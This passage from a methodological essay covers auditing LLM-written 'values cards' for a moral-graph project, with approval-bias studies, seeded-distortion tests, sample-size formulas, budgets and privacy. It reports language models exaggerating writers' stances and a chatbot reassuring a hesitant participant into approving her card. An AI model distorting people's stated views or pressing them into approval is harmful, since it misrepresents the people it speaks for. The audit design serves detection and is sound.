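Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a second study with 669 writers, the researchers warned some that this tends to happen, and those writers edited no more than the others.

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from a third study, in which the researchers generated several versions of each paragraph and used the one that seemed likely to distort the writer's stance least. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also reduced how often writers preferred the model's version, from 59% of cases to 49%, probably because the more accurate paragraphs made the writers sound less clear and confident. A project that chose its card-writing prompt by participants' approval could therefore choose the less faithful one.

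The models also changed some people's paragraphs much more than others'. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, since unusually low ratings are partly due to chance. But if people in one culture write more tentatively than people in another, the same editing would alter their stated views more, and their approval rate might not show the difference.

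All the writers lived in the UK and wrote about politics. They had little at stake, and a mother may read a values card about her son more carefully. Heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study did notice that their essays sounded less like them. Still, this experiment is the closest one to asking people to approve a values card, and it suggests that approval can rise while accuracy falls.

### Cards that fit almost anyone

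People also accept descriptions of themselves that would suit nearly everybody, a tendency psychologists call the Forer effect. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them what he said was an individual profile. The profiles were identical, with most of the sentences taken from an astrology book. On average, the students rated the profiles' accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

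Values cards seem vulnerable to it because they are short, positive and about things most people cherish. A card about nurturing a child's own motivation to learn, for example, would suit most parents. There is slight evidence of this in the American trial, where the researchers showed participants cards from their chosen scenario mixed with cards from the other two and asked which would be wise to apply in their own scenario. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others.

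Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations, a property they want in a moral graph. You would also expect this result if many of the cards were too general to express any particular person's values. The result can't show which explanation is right, because the software had already picked cards similar to each participant's own value.

A simple experiment would help. A project could show each participant a card from a random stranger's interview about the same scenario, as well as her own, and ask the same question about both. Then

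discrimination = approval of own card − approval of a stranger's card

If 89% of people approve their own card and 80% approve a stranger's, the cards barely distinguish one person from another. The project can show participants strangers' cards without deceiving them, since it never has to claim the cards are their own. It should report the result for each cultural group, because vague cards may fit strangers better in some groups than in others.

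### People who tend to agree

Some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content, and this tendency varies between countries. Harzing (2006), in *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research*, compared 26 countries and found differences in response style large enough to threaten comparisons between countries. These differences were related to countries' collectivism and acceptance of differences in rank. People also gave more answers in the middle of the scale when the questionnaire was in English, and more extreme answers when it was in their native language.

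So equal approval rates don't show equal fidelity. Here is an invented example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cards that are distorted | 10% | 30% |
| Approval of faithful cards | 95% | 95% |
| Approval of distorted cards | 35% | 75% |
| Overall approval | 89% | 89% |

The pipeline distorts group B's cards three times as often, but people in group B are more reluctant to object, and the two effects cancel out. Among the approved cards, about 4% of group A's and 25% of group B's are distorted. A team that reported only the bottom row would conclude that it had treated both groups equally well.

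Bias could also lower group B's approval rate if its members were more willing to criticise a card, even though their cards were just as accurate. Researchers can't correct for this using a country's average level of agreement with questionnaires, because someone who agrees with a questionnaire may still contradict a chatbot, or the reverse.

### Member checking

Qualitative researchers have long argued about member checking, a similar practice in which they return transcripts, summaries or findings to participants and ask whether the material is right. Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Member checking*, ask whether the practice makes research more trustworthy or is "merely a nod to validation".

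Participants can approve nearly everything even when a person has written the summaries. *Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors* describes a study in which researchers interviewed 33 older people up to three times and sent them a summary after each interview. Only one participant, on one occasion, felt that the researchers had misinterpreted her. During later home visits, all 25 people who took part recognised themselves very well in the researchers' descriptions. These results make 89% look unremarkable, although the summaries may simply have been good.

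Defenders of member checking value it mainly as a conversation. Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026), in *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, took their preliminary findings to 88 people in and around Pù Mát National Park in Vietnam. The villagers were willing to disagree. They re-ranked the importance of the hardships the researchers had identified and added new examples. The researchers attribute this willingness to the pictures they used, their repeated visits, and the Vietnamese assistants who led the sessions.

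Older men and people in leadership positions often spoke more, while women and younger people tended to defer. People less fluent in Vietnamese seemed to find the sessions more tiring. Of the 88 participants, 52 hadn't taken part in the earlier research, so they could judge whether the findings fitted their community but not whether the researchers had understood their own words. Rakowski and colleagues conclude that the method's greatest value is not in confirming truth.

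*Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* includes in its list of ten common misperceptions the belief that good qualitative research requires member checking. Participants are often poorly prepared to judge findings that combine many people's answers, and rereading painful material can upset them. The paper recommends that interviewers ask clarifying questions during the interview instead. In a values project, the problem of judging combined findings applies much more to a whole moral graph than to one person's card. The recommendation is sensible, but a chatbot that asks clarifying questions can also lead the participant.

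Thomas, an emeritus professor who taught research methods, found little evidence that member checks improve findings. He thinks they can be useful for getting participants' approval to use quotations or case studies. This seems right for values cards too. Endorsement is most clearly useful as consent, since a project shouldn't publish a card as somebody's value if that person rejects it, even if the card is faithful.

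Even consent requires that a participant know what she is agreeing to. The Christian participant gave conditional approval after the chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her. Her approval was therefore poor consent to putting the card in a graph designed to guide ChatGPT's replies to other people.

Approval also gives some protection against gross errors. Hall's participants caught nearly half of the complete reversals without being asked to look for them, and would probably have caught more if asked directly. But an objection is much better evidence than an approval. In the table, group B's members object to 25% of distorted cards and 5% of faithful ones, so an objection multiplies the odds of distortion by five, while an approval reduces them by only about a fifth. It makes sense to investigate every objection, including one that a participant drops after the chatbot asks her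 again.

### Harder tests for participants

Participants give better evidence when the task is harder to pass by being agreeable. In the simplest such task, a line-up, the participant sees her own card among four similar ones from other people who chose the same scenario, and picks the one that fits her best. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If 70% of Americans and 50% of Indians pick their own card, the Indian cards probably contain less of what distinguishes their owners from other people. Reliably detecting a gap of that size takes about 93 people in each group.

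People might recognise a phrase from the chat instead of the value itself, so the other cards should cover the same topics in similar language. The test doesn't suit merged cards, which belong to several people, so the project would have to use each participant's original draft instead.

Auditors could also have participants compare two cards blind, one written by a person and one by the model, both from the same transcript. Participants should be asked which card is closer to what they meant, not which they prefer. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that even this question can favour the model's card. Since participants may choose the model's card for its polish, a choice of the plainer human card is stronger evidence that the model lost some of what they meant.

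#### Asking what is missing

Participants might find more errors if the project asked them what the card leaves out before asking whether they approve of it. The project could show the mother her own two sentences beside the card and ask whether it matters that the card doesn't mention the boy's grandfather, then ask the same about the family's *izzat*.

Whether a judge approves a rewrite can depend on how the question is asked. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), the language model DeepSeek rejected a text whose only edit changed "often" to "always", but approved a broader rewrite containing the same change, which it called minor. When given a checklist, it rejected the broader rewrite. This is one case involving a model, so it doesn't show that people would behave the same way.

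Some evidence suggests that active tasks help people too. In *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, a study of Indigenous people's experiences in British Columbia, six participants used coloured paper and markers to work through the analysis with researchers. The participants prompted the researchers to revise concepts that didn't match their experience. The older people who only received summaries raised almost no objections, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

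Most people can name something a short card omits, so these questions will also produce false alarms. Asking the same questions about human-written cards would show how many to expect.

#### Planting changes

The most informative test is to plant a seeded distortion in the cards of a random subset of participants and count how many object. One card might lose a condition, and another might turn a duty into a choice. The share of people who object is the sensitivity of participants' approval as a check. The project also needs the false-alarm rate, which it can estimate from objections to cards that human coders have found faithful. Then, for the ordinary cards,

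share distorted = (objection rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Both groups in the table object to 11% of their cards overall and to 5% of the faithful ones, but sensitivity is 65% in group A and 25% in group B. The formula gives 6/60, or 10%, for group A and 6/20, or 30%, for group B, which recovers the difference that does not appear in the equal approval rates.

The estimate for group B is fragile, because the formula would give 40% if the group's sensitivity were 20% instead of 25%. The planted changes also have to be about as noticeable as the model's real distortions. Editing a single line is safer than having a model rewrite the whole card around the change, because a review of 24 rewrites for *Same Change, Different Meaning* found an unplanned change in 20 of them.

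This test involves deception, so it needs ethical approval and a debriefing in the same session. Hall and colleagues showed their participants how the trick worked. Debriefing matters because people can come to like an option more after mistakenly accepting it as their choice, as Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. The project should restore the correct card, explain the change, and let the participant withdraw her answers.

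During the debriefing, the interviewer can also ask participants whether they noticed anything odd. Some will probably say that they did but didn't like to mention it. Counting them separately in each group would help distinguish politeness from inattention.

#### A second look

When a participant endorses a card at the end of an interview, she is tired and the chatbot's wording is fresh in her mind. A few days later, the project could send her the card and her own words in her own language. Caretta (2014), in *Challenging hierarchical research relations and improving research trustworthiness*, describes a similar process in Kenya and Tanzania, using pamphlets in local languages. Participants could correct or add to what they had said, and the process could reveal where the researcher had misunderstood community practices.

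Before showing the card again, the project should ask the participant to describe in her own words what matters to her in the same situation. Otherwise she may only be remembering what she approved. If the mother writes about her son's motivation this time, the interview may have clarified or changed her view. If she writes about the family's *izzat* and his grandfather again, the card probably needs correcting, even though she approved it. Some people won't reply, so the project should report how many in each group did.

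## Which checks catch which distortions, and what they cost

Each check works on different material, so none of them covers the whole pipeline. The table below sets the seven kinds of distortion, plus slanted transition stories, against the main checks:

- Own words: people code each card claim by claim against its source record.
- Merging: people sort cards blind and trace final values back to the records beneath them.
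- Varied: the project randomly varies the interviewer, the questions or the direction of the stories.
- Native and community: reviewers of each sort judge the cards, with the full interview if they need it.
- Approval: participants say whether the card expresses what they care about.

M marks an entry that rests on a measurement of a similar error, and R marks one that rests on reasoning.

| Distortion | Own words | Back-translation | Merging | Varied | Native | Community | Approval |
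|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Likely, R | May, M | May, R | Cannot, R | Likely, R | Likely, R | May, R |
| Near equivalent | May, R | May, M | May, R | Cannot, R | Likely, M | Likely, R | May, R |
| Duty recast as choice | Likely, R | May, R | May, R | Cannot, R | Likely, R | Likely, R | May, R |
| Softened stance | Likely, R | May, M | May, R | Cannot, R | Likely, R | May, R | May, M |
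| Merged values | Cannot, R | Cannot, R | Likely, R | Cannot, R | May, R | May, R | May, R |
| Steering by questions | Cannot, R | Cannot, R | Cannot, R | Likely, R | May, R | May, R | Cannot, R |
| Excluded value | May, R | Cannot, R | May, R | May, R | May, R | May, R | Cannot, R |
| Slanted story | Cannot, R | Cannot, R | Cannot, R | Likely, R | May, R | May, R | Cannot, R |

Only five of the 56 entries rest on measurement, and none of those measurements used values cards. They used translated manuals and questionnaires, and people's moral and political opinions. This lack of direct evidence matters a lot for the 13 "likely" entries, only one of which rests on measurement. The "cannot" entries mostly follow from what a check compares, so they depend little on measurement.

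No check is likely to catch an excluded value, which is another reason to count the people in each group who got no card.

### Planting known changes

Seeded distortions could replace most of the guesses in the table with numbers. A project starts with cards that two people have independently judged faithful. Someone who won't review the cards then alters half of them, making one change per card, such as dropping a condition or turning "must" into "should". The reviewers get all the cards in random order.

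Suppose the Hindi reviewers flag 30 of 40 changed cards and 4 of 40 unchanged ones. Their sensitivity is 75%, give or take 13 percentage points, and their false-alarm rate is 10%, give or take 9. The project has to repeat this test for every language and group, because a check that works in Tamil can fail in Hindi. It needs about 55 changed cards in each language to distinguish a sensitivity of 75% from one of 50%.

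The planted changes must also be about equally hard to spot in every group. If the Hindi cards lose a whole sentence and the American cards lose an adjective, the Hindi reviewers will look better than they are. Invented errors tend to be tidier than real ones, so the best changes to plant are probably real errors that coders found in an earlier round.

Some distortions don't happen on a single card, so the project has to plant them elsewhere. To test the sorters, it can put two clearly different values under one merged card and see whether the sorters separate them. To test the coders, it can add leading questions to some transcripts and count how many the coders mark. To test whether exclusion gets caught, it can include interviews that clearly state a value but have no card, and see whether anybody objects.

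A project could also hire people from each community to play participants. Each actor is given a written value, such as a duty to fast, and takes the interview. Since the project knows the value in advance, it can check whether a duty is still recorded as a duty at the end of the pipeline. Actors are presumably harder to steer than real participants, so this check would underestimate steering.

### Checks that miss the same errors

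If one check catches 70% of distortions and another catches 67%, together they catch about 90% only if their misses are independent, and often they aren't.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tests two automatic checks for translation errors. Three language models translated Buddhist scriptures from Pali, an ancient Indian language, into English, and a panel of three other models labelled 207 major errors in a sample of 3,000 translations. The first check translated the English back into Pali and compared the spelling with the original. The second gave a high score to passages with rare wording and to translations that differed from the other models' versions.

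Each check picked out the 600 translations it scored as riskiest, or 20% of the sample. Back-translation caught 139 of the major errors and the other check caught 147, but 128 of these were the same errors. Together they caught

139 + 147 − 128 = 158

or 76% of the 207. Independent checks would have caught

1 − (1 − 139/207) × (1 − 147/207) ≈ 90%

So the two checks both missed 49 errors, when independent checks would have missed about 20.

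Overlap like this can also make an audit look complete when it isn't. Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by trapping twice and counting how many animals they catch both times. An auditor who applied this method to the two checks would estimate 139 × 147 / 128, or about 160 errors, and conclude that the checks had missed only two. But this estimate also assumes that the checks catch errors independently.

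Using both checks means reading more than 600 translations, because their lists differ. When Metzger combined them into one score and kept to 600, the number of errors caught rose only from 147 to about 150.

Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to values interviews. Metzger deliberately filled the sample with risky translations. The 500 riskiest contained about 140 of the 207 errors, and he had chosen them partly by the same measures that the second check uses. Any two sensible checks might agree on such cases, so the overlap could be smaller in an ordinary sample. It would also change with a different review budget. The labels also came from a panel of models, although the panel had identified 93% of the errors that Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, considered major when he labelled 500 of the translations himself. Finally, mistranslating scripture is a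 very different error from leaving somebody's grandfather out of a values card.

But the reason for the overlap probably applies here too. Both checks did well on the same unusual passages, and two checks of a values card could easily share a weakness in the same way. If *izzat* is unfamiliar to both a coder and a model judge, both will miss its absence. Pairing checks that use different material, such as a card comparison and a test of the interview questions, makes more sense than comparing the same card in two ways.

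Adding a check can make the results worse. Metzger's best method was to have three strong models score each translation, which put 95% of the major errors in the fifth of translations ranked riskiest. Combining these scores with either of the other checks made the ranking less accurate. The 95% is too high because the same three models had labelled the errors. In the set that Metzger labelled himself, the figure was 74%.

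To find out how much its own checks overlap, a project can run all of them on the same seeded cards.

### How many cards to read

If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen cards and find no distortions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, they would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one. This limit is about 10% for 30 cards and 3% for 100. If the reviewers catch only 60% of distortions, the limit for 100 cards rises to 5%.

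This applies to each group separately. Finding nothing in 600 cards from six languages puts the overall rate below 0.5%, but the rate in any one language could still be 3%.

Comparing groups takes more reading. For a test with the usual settings (a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of cards needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

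Distinguishing a distortion rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 cards per group (196 by this calculation). Distinguishing 10% from 30% takes about 60 per group, and distinguishing 10% from 15% takes about 680.

These figures hold only if reviewers make no errors. If reviewers catch 80% of distorted cards and wrongly flag 10% of the others, they will flag 17% of the cards in the first group and 24% in the second. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, and the number of cards needed rises from about 200 to about 520 per group. Better training for reviewers may therefore help more than extra cards.

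Six languages also make 15 pairs to compare, so at least one pair may well look different by chance. The project should decide before the audit which comparisons matter most.

### Prices

Klingefjord and colleagues report that each participant in the American trial took about 15 minutes and used about 35,000 tokens, the short pieces of text by which companies bill for model use. For 600 participants, that comes to about 150 hours and 21 million tokens.

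*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price of a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna. The price tracker *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) covers a mid-priced one, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and a rate table from OpenAI cover two expensive ones. Companies charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). The trial's figure doesn't separate the two, so the last column gives a range from the cost if all the text were input to the cost if it were all output.

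| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 600 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2–$11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $42–$210 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $168–$840 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $210–$1,050 |

The trial used an older model and English interviews. Newer models may use extra tokens to reason before answering, and some languages need more tokens for the same sentence. Even if the total tripled, the model would still cost far less than the people who check its work.

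Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour. Prolific adds a fee of a third of that pay for universities and non-profits, or about 43% for companies. At the minimum rate, a non-profit would pay $2,400 for 600 interviews of 15 minutes.

Published pay for reviewers varies much more:

- Translators employed in the United States had median pay of $28.93 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*.
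- The Medical Research Council, a British funder, pays members of the public £27.50 an hour to review documents, according to MRC's *Guidance on payment for public partners*.
- The Justice Institute of British Columbia pays Indigenous Elders $100 an hour, presumably in Canadian dollars, with a two-hour minimum (JIBC (2024) sets out the scale).

Translation companies usually charge by the word. The Language Bank's *Comprehensive Language Services* (2026), a rate card for researchers in San Francisco, lists translation at $0.18 to $0.25 a word and back-translation with a comparison report at $0.35 to $0.45. Prices also depend on the language. In UAB's *Fees*, from a university in Barcelona, translation to or from Arabic, Korean, Japanese or Chinese costs about 2.4 times as much as it does for English.

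### A budget for 600 participants

Suppose a non-profit interviews 100 people in each of six languages, one of which is English. The budget below covers only the audit, and leaves out staff salaries, software, ethical review and taxes. It rests on these assumptions:

- Participants cost $16 an hour, including Prolific's fee. Everyone else except translators earns $36 an hour, roughly the Medical Research Council's rate at $1.30 to the pound.
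- Writing a statement before the interview takes a participant three minutes, and a second look at the card takes five. All participants do both.
- Two coders per language get two hours of training each. Comparing a card with its source record takes a coder 10 minutes.
- The seeded test uses 40 changed and 40 untouched cards per language. Each takes 10 minutes to prepare, and two coders read it.
- Three people per language spend five hours each sorting merged cards.
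- Human interviewers question another 600 people for 30 minutes each, and spend 45 minutes per person including preparation. The project randomly assigns people to them or to the model. Two coders then spend 10 minutes each on every transcript.
- Two people write cards from each of 25 source records per language, at 20 minutes a card, and two coders check each card.
- Team translation covers 500 words of fixed questions and the 30 highest-ranked cards, at 60 words each, in five languages. Two translators write separate drafts at $0.25 a word, and two other people spend eight hours each reviewing them in each language.
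- Nine community reviewers per language each read 20 disputed cards, at 10 minutes a card.

| Check | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | $480 | $480 | $480 |
| Training coders | $864 | $864 | $864 |
| Comparing cards with records | $2,160 (30 per language) | $7,200 (all 100) | $7,200 (all 100) |
| Seeded distortions | – | $8,640 | $8,640 |
| Sorting merged cards | – | $3,240 | $3,240 |
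| Human interviewers | – | – | $28,200 |
| Human-written cards | – | – | $7,200 |
| Team translation | – | – | $8,630 |
| Community panel | – | – | $6,480 |
| Second look | – | – | $800 |
| Total | $3,504 | $20,424 | $71,734 |

The three budgets come to about $6, $34 and $120 per participant. Even the lowest is more than it costs to pay people for the original interviews, which may be why projects skip most of these checks.

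The least certain assumption is the 10 minutes per card. If reading and preparing each card took 20 minutes, the medium budget would rise to about $36,000. A pilot with a few cards in each language would quickly show how long they take.

Reversing half of the transition stories isn't in the table because it adds no work for participants, who read three stories anyway. Randomising the order of the questions is left out for the same reason. Both checks take a little programming and some analysis.

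Back-translation is missing too. Translating the same questions and cards once, at $0.25 a word, and having a company translate them back, at $0.40 a word, would cost about $7,500. That is only about $1,100 less than team translation, which did much better in the German test.

### Delay

Automatic checks are quick. Most of the model judges in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* needed more than eight seconds per judgement, so judging 600 cards would take perhaps an hour and a half, even one at a time.

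People are slower. In the medium budget, each coder needs 30 hours to read 180 cards, or about a week and a half at four hours a day. In the high budget, the questions and cards total 2,300 words, or about seven pages. For a text of that length, UAB adds a 30% urgency surcharge if the work is due in under seven working days. With time for recruiting and training coders and resolving their disagreements, a medium audit would probably take at least a month.

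OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol eight weeks later. An audit of one doesn't show how faithfully the other writes cards, so a project should keep the same model version until the audit ends. If it switches later, it can have the new model write cards from the stored source records and give coders a sample of those cards. The new model might also ask different questions, which only new interviews can test.

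### Privacy

Nearly every check in the table needs the source record, which is the most sensitive thing a project stores. In the American trial, one participant described a pregnancy scare and what she would have done about it. Removing names may not protect someone like her if she also mentions her church, job and the size of her town.

Community review makes it harder to keep participants anonymous, because the person best able to understand a participant's words may also recognise her. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing reviewers from a different town, showing them only the passages they need, and asking participants before the interview whether people from their community may read their answers.

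Participants should also be told that the company running the model may keep its own copy. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though eligible customers can arrange for it to keep none.

Deleting the records as soon as the cards are finished would be safer for participants, but then nobody could audit the cards. A reasonable compromise is to delete the records by a set date after the audit and keep only the codes and a few quotations that participants have agreed to publish. The project then can't rerun the pipeline on the old records with a new model, but it shouldn't keep people's confessions indefinitely in case they turn out to be useful.

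### Small communities

On the medium budget, the audit needs about 90 hours of work from speakers of each language. On the high budget, it needs about 280 hours. That work takes roughly 20 people, not counting translators, because the same person shouldn't plant errors and then look for them. It's easy to find 20 Hindi speakers, but in a community of 500 adults, 20 workers and the 200 participants would make up 44% of the adults. Many would know each other, which weakens their privacy and the independence of their judgements.

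The people such a community trusts to speak about its values probably also get requests from universities, companies and governments, so a project shouldn't expect them to accept its standard rate. The Ktunaxa Nation (2026), an Indigenous nation in British Columbia, publishes rates that it encourages outside projects to treat as a minimum, and says participants should be paid within 10 business days. At its rate for Elders of C$100 an hour, the 90 hours of review would cost about C$9,000.

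For a small community, it seems better to run fewer checks and let the community choose them. For example, ten people could read 30 cards together and discuss what is missing. This wouldn't produce a reliable distortion rate, but neither would 100 interviews that nobody had time to review properly. The community should also be able to decline the checks, and the project should then say that it has no audited data for that group.

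### What to do first

With the low budget, a project should start with the steps it can't add later, which are storing the source records, collecting the written statements, reversing half the stories and randomising the order of the questions. After the interviews, it should count the people without cards and read every objection from a participant. Coders should compare the 30 random cards per language only after that, because they may learn from the objections what to look for. The coders should come from the participants' communities and read both languages, since one such person can do much of the work of both a native-speaker reviewer and a community reviewer.

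Thirty cards per language are enough to show that a pipeline regularly drops people's reasons, but not enough to rank the languages. If the main worry is a difference between two groups, it would be better to use all 180 comparisons on those two. With 90 cards each, the project could distinguish a rate of 10% from one of about 26%.

With the medium budget, the seeded test should come before the main comparison. If the Indonesian coders miss half of the planted changes, the team can retrain or replace them before spending $7,200 on results it can't trust. Sorting the merged cards comes next, because the sorters need the coders' list of faithful cards to separate errors in merging from errors in writing.

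The high budget requires more planning. The questions need team translation before the interviews begin, and the human interviews have to run at the same time as the model's so that the project can randomly assign people to one or the other. The second look should follow within days. The human-written cards should be ready before the main comparison so that coders can judge both sets without knowing which is which. The community panel goes last because it reads the cards that coders disagreed about.

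A project that can afford only part of the extra $51,000 should spend about $9,400 on human interviewers in two languages, because comparing cards with participants' own words can't detect whether the chatbot's questions steered what participants said.
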